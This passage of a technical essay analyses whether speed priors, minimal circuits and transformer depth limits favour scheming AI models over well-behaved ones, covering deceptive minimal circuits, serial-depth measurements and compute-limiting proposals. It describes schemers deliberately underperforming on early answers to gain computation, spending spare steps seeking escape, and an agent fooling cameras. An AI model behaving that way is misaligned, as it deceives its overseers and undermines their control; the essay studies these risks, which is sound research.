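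Schemers, fitness-seekers and collections of drives can all score well, so which one training produces depends on other factors, including speed. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that speed may favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a fitness-seeker does not have to work out why being selected is useful. It may favour collections of drives over both, because a drive suited to one situation is faster to apply than general reasoning about reward. They add that schemers and fitness-seekers could use the same fast rules for routine work, which would remove much of the difference in speed.

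Other considerations favor different outcomes. A single goal that covers every situation may take fewer parameters than many separate drives, and far more possible long-term goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking. Collections of drives also do worse in unfamiliar situations, so training favors replacing them if its tasks vary enough. Mallen and Shlegeris do not specify how to weigh these considerations against each other.

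A reader of their essay questioned whether speed belongs on the list. The reader argued that slow thinking could count against a model only by lowering its reward, in which case speed is already part of what training selects for. According to the reply, this is true in some cases, such as when there is an explicit penalty on the length of written reasoning. But within a single forward pass, the network's depth limits how many steps can follow one another, whatever the reward. Gradient descent might also have an inductive bias towards shorter chains of computation.

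Carlsmith had drawn the same distinction between speed as a contribution to reward and speed as an extra training criterion. The reader's objection seems mostly right. A depth limit can exclude a schemer that needs too many steps, but if the schemer and the stored-goal program both fit within the limit, it favours neither. An inductive bias towards shorter computations would favour the stored goal, but the reply gives no evidence that such a bias exists.

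*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a different reason to expect fitness-seekers. A schemer needs machinery that makes it seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If that condition never changes its behaviour in training, the machinery has no use there and may gradually disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake. This argument does not require a large w, because removing the machinery makes the program shorter and faster. It does assume that training removes harmless parts, which a process with a lot of slack may not do.

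The same work notes that a model can skip most explicit reasoning about reward and still behave as though it wanted reward. If schemers can skip most of their reasoning too, speed gives fitness-seekers only a small advantage. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judged fitness-seekers more likely than classic schemers and, early on, easier to defend against, though this ranking did not come from measuring what training favours.

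### If goals are part of the search

All of these comparisons treat a search program as a general search procedure with a goal plugged into it. One reader of the anonymous essay thought this was wrong, because nobody knows how to get gradient descent to produce general-purpose thinking with the goals separated out, and a trained network may have no single place where one goal could be swapped for another.

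The author replied that this would strengthen the argument, because if a goal consists of many heuristics spread through the search, a second goal takes far more space and a model could not easily switch between the two. This is a reasonable answer for the program that stores two goals. It is less convincing for the schemer with one simple goal, because d is then the difference in length between two whole search procedures rather than two short descriptions, and could be thousands of bits in either direction.

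Carlsmith describes a possible advantage for straightforward models in this case. If two people stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he wants the money at the end to make paperclips, the first may well be better at it, having developed tastes and habits that suit the work. If a model's goals are tied to its skills in this way, one that cares about its task might outperform an equally capable schemer. Carlsmith considers the argument speculative and gives it little weight, partly because people with purely practical motives often do very well.

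The reader also gave an example of deception that does not fit the three programs. Suppose developers train an agent to keep some diamonds safe and judge its work through cameras. The agent learns that the cameras determine its score, and it fools them if it gets the chance. It never had a separate long-term goal or had to work out why it should do well in training, so there is no extra reasoning for a running-time penalty to apply to.

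## When the fastest solution itself searches for programs

Training may select a program that takes in a task, tries out candidate programs, and runs one that works. The program that finally acts is then the one this inner search finds. A penalty on running time applies to the whole process, and the inner search may still select a program that is short but slow.

Suppose the search tries n candidates. Each takes m steps to generate, f steps to run on the task's examples and s steps to score, and the chosen program then takes f* steps to produce the answer. The total is

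n · (m + f + s) + f*.

With 1,000 candidates, m = s = 10 and f = f* = 1,000, the total is 1,021,000 steps. The chosen program's final run accounts for about 0.1% of them. If a program twice as fast is 2,000th on the list, reaching it takes another 1,020,000 steps and saves only 500 in the final run, so the fastest search stops at the slower program.

The easiest way to list programs is from shortest to longest, so a schemer ten bits shorter than a program with a stored goal comes up about a thousand times sooner. If the schemer does well on the examples, the search stops before reaching the other program.

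### Circuit size and circuit depth

Researchers have mostly studied this problem with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, which determines how long the circuit takes if gates can work in parallel.

A circuit uses all its gates on every input, whereas a program can store a huge table and read one entry. Commenting on Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021), the researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that minimal circuits therefore differ from the fastest programs. If a table has 2^20 (about a million) one-bit entries, a program that can jump to any address needs perhaps a few dozen steps to look one up. A circuit for a typical table on n-bit inputs needs about 2^n/n gates, or roughly 52,000 here, where n =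 20, though its depth can stay small.

Penalizing depth also leaves most of a circuit unconstrained. If one task needs 100 layers, the parts that handle other tasks can use up to 100 layers without increasing the penalty.

### Can a minimal circuit contain a schemer?

Christiano had earlier asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", Christiano's term for an unwanted optimizer. Suppose a circuit predicts well only because it works out, on every run, that predicting well serves some other goal. Replacing that reasoning with its conclusion gives a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and can never reach a different conclusion. Christiano suspected that the fastest solutions contain no daemons, but thought the question mattered little in itself, because realistic training methods also strongly favour simplicity.

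This intuition is hard to prove. Nobody has an exact definition of a daemon, and cryptography could scramble a circuit so that no efficient method could find and remove the unnecessary reasoning. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it. The intuition also applies only to schemers. Proxy goals reduce the reasoning a circuit needs, so a minimal circuit may well have them, as Christiano accepted when a reader brought up human evolution.

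In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a search program. The conjecture is broader than Christiano's question because it covers search for any goal. A minimal circuit that searched for ways to achieve exactly the intended goal would refute the conjecture without answering Christiano's question.

### One task built from many

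Hubinger answered Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, also in 2019, with a construction that makes two assumptions.

The essay describes each task T by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of the starting states, the effects of each action, and the reward for each step. A policy π specifies an action for every state, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward. A policy counts as deceptive on a task if it behaves deceptively in at least one of the task's states.

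The first assumption is that for some set of N tasks, the smallest circuit whose average expected reward is at least B, called π_learn, searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might all have the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples". The second assumption is that on one of these tasks, T_bad, π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy.

Hubinger then combines the N tasks into a single task, T\*:

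1. The states of T\* are the states of all the original tasks, kept separate even where two tasks have identical states.
2. Each state keeps the actions and rewards it had in its own task.
3. T\* starts by picking one of the tasks at random, each with probability 1/N, and then picks a starting state from that task.
4. Actions have their original effects and never lead from one task to another.

The expected reward on T\* is therefore

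V_T\*(π) = (1/N) · Σ_T V_T(π),

which is just the average over the original tasks. A circuit reaches B on T\* exactly when its average on the set is at least B, so the smallest such circuit is again π_learn. The states of T_bad are among the states of T\*, so π_learn is deceptive on T\* too.

An average reward is also weak evidence of performance on any one task. With 1,000 tasks and rewards between 0 and 1, failing T_bad completely lowers the average by at most 0.001.

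One reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that π_learn searches. It works for any property of a circuit's behaviour. If the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, there is a single task whose minimal circuit has it. The converse is trivial, since a set can contain just one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general and explained that the discussion of search was meant to make the assumptions plausible.

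The formal step therefore adds little, and the case for deceptive minimal circuits rests on the two assumptions. The first also contradicts the 2019 conjecture, because a circuit that searches for good policies is a search program. Hubinger adds that the result does not straightforwardly carry over to real machine learning systems. The danger is also different, because the harm comes from a policy that π_learn finds, even though π_learn may be looking for policies that do exactly what the designers want.

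### Would the smallest circuit search for policies?

Another reader doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier, but the smallest circuit may also be one that nobody knows how to write. If favoring speed removes unnecessary deception, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. With several tasks, the circuit could check which task it has and apply the stored policy for it.

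Hubinger replied that stored policies need more gates for every added task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For example, it would be surprising if anything found the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function faster than a method like gradient descent. The reader accepted that a table would lose on a large enough set of tasks, but expected a combination of very good heuristics to win instead. This is close to Vendrov's objection that search wastes computation that could go into a better policy, and the exchange did not settle that objection.

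Carauleanu suggested that a compressed table might grow as slowly as a learning algorithm does. A commenter responded that good compression requires an algorithm of its own. Ordinary compression software can do little to shrink petabytes of chess endgame tables, but a program of a few kilobytes can compute them. The program that best balances length and time would probably store the most common endgames and compute the rest when needed. That program would search for moves, whereas Hubinger's argument requires a search for policies or programs.

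The second assumption is more plausible if inner searches favour simple programs, and if the simplest programs that fit are schemers. Two studies of language-model-style training bear on the first of these conditions. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, treat a network that predicts the next item in a sequence as a learning algorithm. The network's weights are the algorithm, and its internal activity encodes a model inferred from the items so far. The training loss then equals the number of bits needed to encode the sequence when each item is encoded with a model learned from the earlier ones:

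L = Σ_i −log2 p_i(d_(i+1)),

where p_i is the model inferred from the first i items, and d_(i+1) is the next item. Suppose each item is a coin-like yes or no. A learner that guesses blindly three times and then knows the rule uses about three bits, and one that needs twenty guesses uses about twenty. Simple rules usually take fewer examples to learn, so a low total favours networks that infer simple models. The researchers tested this on small artificial problems, including a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with about 1.7 million possible codes. Training on next-item prediction produced learners that generalised better than training that only rewarded fitting the examples already seen, although some learners underfitted or failed on new kinds of task.

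*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a mixture of simple and complex tasks consistently identified the simplest hypothesis sufficient to explain the data. How they do this internally is an open question. The results make it quite believable that a trained network could internally prefer simpler hypotheses, but they do not show that the networks try out programs one by one. The preference also came from learning to predict from few examples, not from a penalty on running time.

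### Passing the charge down to the inner program

According to Carauleanu, the difficulty is that the fastest meta-learner (a program that learns how to do each task as it runs) need not learn the fastest models. Carauleanu suggests that developers could address this by penalising running time in the training loss. Gradient descent can adjust every part of the network, including the inner learner and the models it produces, so the penalty might make both fast.

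This depends on how often the inner program runs. In the example at the start of this section, halving the chosen program's running time saved 500 steps but took 1,020,000 more steps of search. If the search happens once and the chosen program then runs on more than 2,040 inputs, the longer search reduces the total time. A charge on total time can therefore favor a faster inner program when that program accounts for most of the running time, but it has almost no effect on one that runs once after a long search.

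In 2022, James Lucassen, with Hubinger as a mentor, looked for a more general solution. He wanted a prior that reproduces itself, meaning that the search program it ranks highest would use the same prior to choose among inner programs.

Lucassen's first model of an inner search interleaves program runs. In each round, the search adds the next program from a list ordered by length, then runs every program added so far for one more step. It stops when a program solves the task. A program in place k that needs t steps finishes in about round k + t, so the search picks the solution with the smallest k + t, where k grows exponentially with the program's length. Changing the number of steps per round changes how much running time matters.

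| Program | Place in list | Steps needed | Round finished, 1 step per round | Round finished, 10 steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Faster | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 4,050 |

The search chooses the faster program at one step per round and the shorter one at ten.

To find a prior that reproduces itself, Lucassen varied only the ratio of new programs to steps, and asked which ratio gives the best search program under a given prior. A ratio of 1 to 1 takes almost no bits to write down, while 50 to 51 takes about 11, even though the two searches behave almost identically. The running time also depends on where the successful programs fall in the list, which nobody knows in advance. A small change in the outer prior can therefore make a very different inner search the best one. Many theorems that guarantee a fixed point require small changes to have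 small effects, so Lucassen could not prove that a self-reproducing prior exists. The model is also unrealistic for a strong speed prior, which would favour a search with much better information about where to look.

### Circuits that cannot share gates

Lucassen also tried to make every part of a minimal circuit minimal for its own task. Ordinary circuits lack this property because tasks can share gates. *Quantum Mass Production Theorems* (Kretschmer, 2022) describes an extreme case. Uhlig proved in 1974 that evaluating any function on two separate inputs takes hardly more gates than evaluating the hardest functions on one input.

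The proof splits the function f according to the first bit of its input. Let f_0 be the half for inputs that start with 0, and f_1 the half for inputs that start with 1. Build one circuit for each half and a third for g = f_0 XOR f_1, which outputs 1 where the halves disagree. For a hard function, each circuit is about half as big as a circuit for f. Now take two inputs, x and y:

- If x starts with 0 and y with 1, the circuit for f_0 handles x and the one for f_1 handles y.
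- If both start with 0, f_0 handles x. The other two circuits are free to handle y, since f_1 XOR g equals f_0.
- If both start with 1, f_1 handles y, and f_0 XOR g gives the answer for x.

Three half-size circuits replace four, so the total is 1.5 times the size of one circuit for f instead of twice. Splitting on the first three bits takes nine circuits, each one eighth the size, which brings the total to 1.125 times. (These figures leave out the gates that direct the inputs.) The smallest circuit for both evaluations is therefore too small to contain two separate minimal circuits for f. Similarly, the smallest circuit for a large set of tasks need not contain the smallest circuit for T_bad.

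Lucassen proposed allowing only tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate's output goes to one place. The circuit would then need a separate sub-tree for each task. If one of these were larger than necessary, replacing it with a smaller one would shrink the whole circuit, so in a minimal tree every sub-tree would be minimal too. This is only a sketch of a proof, and it does not rule out a sub-tree that takes the task's label as an input and serves several tasks, which might be possible since only one task is active at a time.

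Trees also have to recompute an intermediate result each time they use it. To check whether an even number of 1,024 bits are 1, an ordinary circuit can combine the bits one at a time with about 4,000 AND, OR and NOT gates. A tree has to compute the result for each half of the bits twice, and the same is true each time those halves are split further. Doubling the number of bits therefore quadruples the tree, and for 1,024 bits it reads its inputs about a million times. Lucassen thought that the restriction would probably prevent useful generalisation altogether. A reader suggested searching through ordinary circuits but penalising each for the size of its expanded tree. This would save computation during the search, but the penalty would still favour circuits that reuse few intermediate results.

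### Charging mainly for the final program

Lucassen's remaining proposals tried to make the final program account for more of the charge. One was to give the model a tool for testing candidate programs and charge less for the steps it uses. In the example with 1,000 candidates, not charging for testing and scoring would reduce the total from 1,021,000 steps to 11,000. Generating the candidates would still take 10,000 of these, so the charge would mostly favour programs that are easy to generate, which tend to be simple. A model might also reduce its charge by running other computations as if they were tests.

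Another proposal was to let the model output either an answer or a new program, and to count only the length and running time of the program that finally answers. If the model sees the input before writing that program, it can work out the answer first and write a program that just prints it, so the measure leaves out the work of finding the answer. If the model doesn't see the input, it has no basis for choosing a program suited to that input.

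Christiano found Hubinger's construction reasonably convincing but did not think it ruled out penalties on computation. Suppose developers find a search method that never produces schemers and works as well as the alternatives. A model they find with it might still use an unsafe method internally to make a long-range forecast. Evaluators can't check the forecast directly, so they have to consider how the model arrived at it. If they understand why the safe method is more reliable, they will prefer forecasts that come from it, and training will reward the model for using it. Christiano called it "totally unclear" whether this would work. The evaluators would need to know which method the model used, and they couldn't tell if the search was hidden in a network's internal activity.

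A simplicity prior may have the same problem. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the simplest search program may rank its own candidates by a different standard of simplicity.

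## Fixed computation per token as a hard limit on running time

A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token. This restricts running time without the penalty that developers would normally have to add to the training process. The restriction is closer to time-bounded complexity, K^t, than to Levin complexity, because it excludes programs that need too much time but does not favor faster programs among those that stay within the limit.

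### The computation in one forward pass

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

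Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and only those count as active.) Attention adds work as the text gets longer, because the model compares the new token with all the earlier ones. With N active parameters, L layers, d numbers per token and T tokens of text, the total is about

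2N + 4·L·T·d

operations, provided that the model has stored its results for the earlier tokens. In each layer, it takes about 2d operations to compare the new token with an earlier one, and another 2d to bring in the earlier token's information.

Many of these operations can happen at the same time. Serial depth counts only the longest chain of operations that have to follow one another. Redwood Research gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

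L · (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 T⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from long sums, which a computer can do by adding numbers in pairs. For 8,192 numbers, this takes thirteen rounds.

Take a model with 64 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and 50 billion active parameters.

| Length of text | Total operations for the next token | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 102 billion | 5,056 |
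| 131,072 tokens | 375 billion | 5,504 |

The longer text takes more than three and a half times as many operations, but the chain of sequential steps is only 9% longer. The model does about 68 million operations per step, so it can do many operations in parallel but relatively few in sequence.

Neither figure depends on how hard the next token is to predict. The model does as much computation to finish a familiar proverb as to give the answer to a difficult calculation. It also cannot stop early. Each layer adds its result to the numbers it received, so an unneeded layer can add roughly zero, but the computer still carries out all of that layer's operations.

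A single pass through this model therefore cannot carry out any procedure that needs more than about 5,500 steps in sequence. In the earlier maze example, the plain path-finder took 2^20 steps per maze, the path-finder with general rules took 2^14, and the stored table took 2^8. If every step depended on the one before, only the table would fit within this limit.

But search can also run in parallel. The circuit described earlier for a maze with 1,000 squares has a depth of only about 110. Its ten rounds take about two billion operations each, in total a fifth of what the model does even with a short text. The model's layers may not be arranged in a way that allows this method, but neither the total computation nor the serial depth rules it out.

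### What shallow circuits can compute

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do as its input gets longer. By the main theorem, one forward pass can solve only problems in the class TC0 if the number of bits the model uses to store each number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

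A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The circuits may use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Attention has to average information from the whole text, and majority gates can do this at a fixed depth. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth. The depth in Redwood Research's formula grows slowly with the length of the text because the formula allows only two inputs per gate. If the precision stays fixed as the text gets longer, the model needs no majority gates and falls into a smaller class, AC0, which provably cannot compute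 even a majority vote.

The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but most conclusions about what a forward pass cannot do need one. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody knew in August 2026 whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it does, the theorem excludes none of those problems. Most researchers believe that TC0 is much smaller.

They often rely on the more specific assumption that TC0 differs from NC1, a class of circuits whose gates have at most two inputs but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. *LED* (2026), a paper on language models that edit their own drafts, restates the known result that NC1 contains TC0. Whether NC1 contains anything more appears to be still open, despite the many results that AI systems produced in autumn 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the November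 proof of Valiant's conjecture gives no technique for separating such classes, because it concerns circuits that only add and multiply.

A standard example of a problem in NC1 uses the 60 rotations that leave a regular icosahedron looking the same. Given a list of these rotations, the task is to find the single rotation that has the same effect as performing them in order. Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC1 can be translated into this one. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth TC0 circuit family solves it for lists of every length.

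He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on this task and had them answer without writing intermediate steps. Two-layer networks could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Longer lists did not change these limits, even though training supplied the correct running result after every rotation.

The theorem concerns input lengths that grow without limit, so it does not predict these numbers. For any single length, a large enough fixed circuit can compute any function of inputs of that length. Rotations can be combined in pairs, so eight layers would be enough for 256 rotations if each layer did one round of pairing. The eight-layer networks handled fewer than half that many, while the two-layer networks handled more than the four this method would allow. The results support a limit that grows with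 depth, but trained networks may not reach the highest limit possible.

Two other results from He and colleagues support this. They tested Qwen3 language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on lists of 4 to 16 rotations. Without reasoning text, none scored above 3%, where guessing would give 1.7%. But the models did equally badly when the 60 moves worked like minutes on a clock, which made the task simple addition, well within TC0. On another set of 60 moves, the small transformers failed because training did not find a shallow circuit that is known to exist. A forward pass may therefore be unable in practice to do tasks that are well within what the theorem allows.

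### Measuring opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written token. The definition applies to a particular model rather than to ever longer inputs. For an ordinary language model whose tokens all count as interpretable, opaque serial depth is the serial depth of one forward pass.

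The circuits use simple gates. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of two, or apply a fairly smooth function to one number. Each counts as one step. For example, a layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the results and applies an activation function has a depth of four. The multiplications take one step because they can happen together, the sum takes two, and the activation takes one.

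A network's depth is then the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit rules out gigantic lookup tables, whose depth is about the number of inputs to the network. It makes little difference for current transformers, which are usually much shallower than such tables, but it could matter for future networks with longer chains of computation. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the operations the network carries out. They do this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths.

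| Model | Upper bound on serial depth | Estimate from automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher because it misses some ways to shorten the chain. It gave a figure of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 28 layers and 11 billion active parameters, much lower than its figure for the similarly sized Gemma 3 12B.

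Redwood Research later proposed a version with more precise rules about which outputs count as interpretable. It found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and said it would be surprised if any closed model exceeded twice that. These figures are close to Carlsmith's assumption of fewer than 10,000 sequential steps, at least for models of Gemma's size.

Depth is an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a model can do. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in Redwood's definition of depth, which counts some long chains of operations that involve very little computation. Training may also produce a program that doesn't use all the depth available to it.

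The bound still matters for search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically cannot solve a general form of planning in which actions have uncertain results. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. The result concerns the hardest cases, though, and a schemer might need only a short plan.

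### A limit instead of a charge

A prior can restrict running time with a hard bound, which excludes slow programs, or a soft bound, which only lowers their weight. Either can be combined with a preference for short descriptions. Levin complexity and the speed priors use soft bounds, whereas a single forward pass imposes a hard one. If training also favours short descriptions, the result resembles K^t, and the exchange rate w between length and time is zero below the limit and infinite above it.

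Suppose a schemer saves 20 bits by storing a simpler goal, but its extra reasoning adds 500 steps to the chain, and the limit is 5,500 steps. The table compares the schemer's total with that of a program that stores the training goal, on an easier task and a harder one.

| Measure | Task takes 4,000 steps | Task takes 5,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| K^t | schemer 20 bits lower | schemer excluded |
| Levin complexity (w = 1) | schemer 19.8 bits lower | schemer 19.9 bits lower |
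| One bit per step | schemer 480 bits higher | schemer 480 bits higher |

The hard limit does nothing to offset the schemer's shorter goal on the easier task, but on the harder task it rules out the schemer, however short its goal is.

The extra reasoning might not even lengthen the chain. If the network can work on the task and reason about training in parallel, the depth is that of the longer computation, plus a little for combining the results. The schemer would then need about 4,000 steps on the easier task, the same as its rival. The 500 steps of reasoning about training add to the chain only if the network needs their result before it can start on the task.

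A hard limit also applies to the most demanding input, while other penalties depend on the average. Suppose a network faces four inputs that take 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 steps. A well-behaved program uses only those steps. A second program spends another 1,500 steps on each of the first three inputs, looking for ways to escape. Both programs use at most 5,000 steps on any input, so a limit on the maximum treats them equally. The second program raises the average from 2,750 steps to 3,875, so a penalty on the average would penalize it more.

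Many of the tokens a language model processes are easy to predict, which could leave plenty of capacity for this kind of extra computation. Training could still penalise that computation indirectly if it made the model's predictions worse.

### When layers are scarce

The answer changes if the network has no capacity to spare. Text is so varied that a better use of a layer could almost always improve some prediction. A schemer that uses part of the network to reason about training can't use that part to predict text, so it may score worse than a program that stores its goal.

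Even a tiny loss could matter. If the displaced computation would have saved a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token in encoding the training text, the loss over a trillion tokens is ten million bits, compared with perhaps 20 bits for a simpler goal. In a network with spare capacity, the same reasoning displaces nothing, so the loss is zero.

This penalty comes from the score, not from running time itself, so it depends on whether the extra reasoning needs the same weights, layers or stored numbers as the task, and whether training can find a better use for them. The small transformers' failure to find a known shallow circuit suggests that training sometimes misses useful options, which weakens the case for a large penalty.

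How much capacity scheming would use depends heavily on what counts as a reasoning step. Carlsmith's rough calculation assumed at least ten steps out of 10,000, or 0.1%. If each step were a single multiplication or addition, ten would hardly be enough for an inference about training. If each took a whole layer, ten would use 16% of the depth of a 64-layer model. In the rotation experiments, networks handled between about 4 and 14 rotations per layer. At that rate, ten equally simple inferences would take one to three layers, or about 2% to 5% of the depth. But those networks had nothing else to learn, and reasoning about training may be harder than combining rotations.

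A schemer also does not have to repeat its reasoning about training at each token, because attention gives each layer access to what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. If the network reaches a conclusion about training in layer 10 while reading the start of a conversation, layer 11 can use that conclusion for every later token. The first ten layers can then be used to process the later tokens themselves. The reasoning would therefore displace less capacity, though the network would still need the weights that produce the conclusion.

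### Repeated steps need separate weights

An ordinary program can use a short loop to repeat a step a million times, storing the instructions only once. A standard transformer has no loops within a forward pass, and each layer has its own weights, so repeating a step in ten layers requires ten copies of the weights for that step.

Time can therefore add to description length even below the limit. Suppose the 2,000-bit path-finder from the maze example consists of 500 bits of setup and a 1,500-bit search step, which it repeats 14 times. Without loops, it needs

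500 + 14 · 1,500 = 21,500

bits. The stored table takes 100 bits plus 200 per maze. With a loop, the path-finder is the shorter program from ten mazes upwards, but without one it is shorter only for more than 107 mazes. The lack of loops makes stored answers more competitive, although enough variety still favours search.

This increase is much steeper than the running-time term in Levin complexity, which is logarithmic. Going from 14 repetitions to 28 adds one bit to that term but 21,000 bits of weights. The increase is closer to a fixed number of bits per step. It applies only to sequential steps, because the network uses the same weights for every token and so can apply one rule to a thousand tokens at once without storing it a thousand times.

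Someone writing the network down could avoid most of the extra length by noting that several layers contain the same weights. Whether this matters depends on what training favours. Gradient descent adjusts every copy separately, and a standard penalty on large weights counts every copy. If the bias of training comes from processes like these, repetition counts heavily against a network, but if training somehow favours the shortest possible description of the whole network, exact copies count very little.

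The need for copies could be a disadvantage for schemers. A schemer has to work out that it should do well in training and then how to do the task. A program with loops could use one planning procedure for both. But if a transformer's planning procedure occupies layers 20 to 30, the conclusion from the first round of planning is available only above layer 30, even to later tokens that read it through attention. A second round in the same forward pass would need another copy of the procedure in higher layers, and this copy could easily take up more space than the schemer saves by having a simpler goal.

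This argument applies only if both problems require planning. A capable model might recognise without planning that good performance is useful, or it might use stored rules for the task. It could also write its conclusion as text and read it at the first layer of the next pass. Architectures that loop through the same layers don't need copies.

### Raising the limit slowly

AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately limiting computation. Developers would start with too little computation for the task and slowly increase it until a program performs well. If a schemer needs more computation than a well-behaved program, the search should find the well-behaved program first.

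In the ideal version, developers search all programs whose average computation is at most C. If none of them performs well enough, they raise C a little and search again. To save time, they could first raise C quickly until they find a program that works, then lower it until nothing works, then raise it again in smaller steps. This would select a program that does the task with close to the lowest possible average computation.

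A simple practical version trains a small network, then slightly larger ones until one solves the task. This limits the maximum running time instead of the average, because the network's size is the same for every input. If each network is 10% larger than the last and training effort is proportional to size, the runs can take up to eleven times as much effort in total as the final one alone. Doubling the size each time reduces the total to at most twice the effort of the final run, but the final network may then have almost twice the capacity it needs.

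Developers could instead run the same network several times on each task, letting it read its earlier outputs, and slowly increase the number of runs. They would not have to retrain from the beginning, but each additional run would add a whole forward pass, which is up to 5,504 steps for the 64-layer model. A schemer that needs only a few hundred extra steps could easily fit into the same number of runs as its rival.

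Even adding one layer at a time controls running time fairly coarsely. In the example model, each layer is 86 steps deep. If a schemer's extra reasoning takes ten steps and the well-behaved program is equally likely to end anywhere within a layer, the schemer needs another layer only about 12% of the time. Reasoning that takes several layers would be much easier to exclude.

Developers can get finer control with a method called early exiting, in which they attach an output to each of several layers and reward the network for giving a good answer at an early one. Easy inputs can then use less computation than hard ones, so the hard limit becomes something like a penalty on average computation. If the reward is too small, it does little to encourage early answers, and if it is too large, the network may exit before doing computation it needs. A model that was already a schemer might also make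 its early answers worse on purpose so that training would allow it more time.

All these methods assume that the search is thorough at each limit. If it misses the well-behaved program at one limit, it may find a schemer at the next. They also assume that a well-behaved program exists that does the same work as the schemer without the extra reasoning. This seems reasonable if the schemer's conclusion could be stored instead of worked out. It is less certain if the fastest way to solve the task is to run an inner search, since that search might select a schemer.

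Another assumption is that developers can tell when the task is solved. That may be possible for a maze or a mathematical proof, but text prediction has no point at which it is solved, because more computation usually keeps improving the predictions. Developers would have to decide how accurate the predictions need to be, and commercial pressure would favour exceeding that level. A general-purpose model also has to handle many tasks, and a limit high enough for the hardest leaves spare computation on the others.

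The tests have to measure more than performance on the training examples, or the first program to pass may be a lookup table. Adding unfamiliar examples would exclude such a table, but a successful program would then need more computation, which would leave more spare computation for a schemer to use on the easier inputs.

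## Reasoning text, recurrence and penalties on length

The limit on a single forward pass applies to each token separately, so a language model can do longer computations by writing more tokens. Reasoning models do this when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Other designs run the same layers several times before each token. Either way, running time can grow while the number of weights stays the same, as in the programs that Levin complexity compares. Developers may then penalize the extra time during training.

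### How written steps add depth

Within a pass, attention only carries results from one layer to the next. But the last layer produces a token that the first layer reads at the start of the next pass, so each written token can extend the chain of sequential steps by the depth of a whole pass.

The 64-layer model from the previous section has a serial depth of 5,056 steps with 1,024 tokens of text. The plain path-finder's 2^20 steps would need at least 208 passes, and the guided path-finder's 2^14 steps would need four. With a window of 131,072 tokens, the limit is 5,504 steps for one pass, but it rises to about 700 million if the model fills the window with its own reasoning. This is still a hard limit, because nothing so far penalizes the model for time below it.

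Combining icosahedron rotations becomes easy with written steps. Small eight-layer networks could follow about 110 rotations in one pass. A model that writes down the running result after each rotation only has to combine that result with the next rotation, which takes a table of 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. The same weights work for a list of any length that fits in the context window.

If the number of reasoning tokens may grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, credit this result to two papers from 2024. Transformers can't solve problems outside P this way because each pass takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes do too. They can solve every problem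 in P because each one has circuits of polynomial size, and a model can write one token per gate, giving the gate's value. It computes each value by looking up the gate's inputs among the earlier tokens and combining them. Two layers are enough for this if the weights may differ for each input length.

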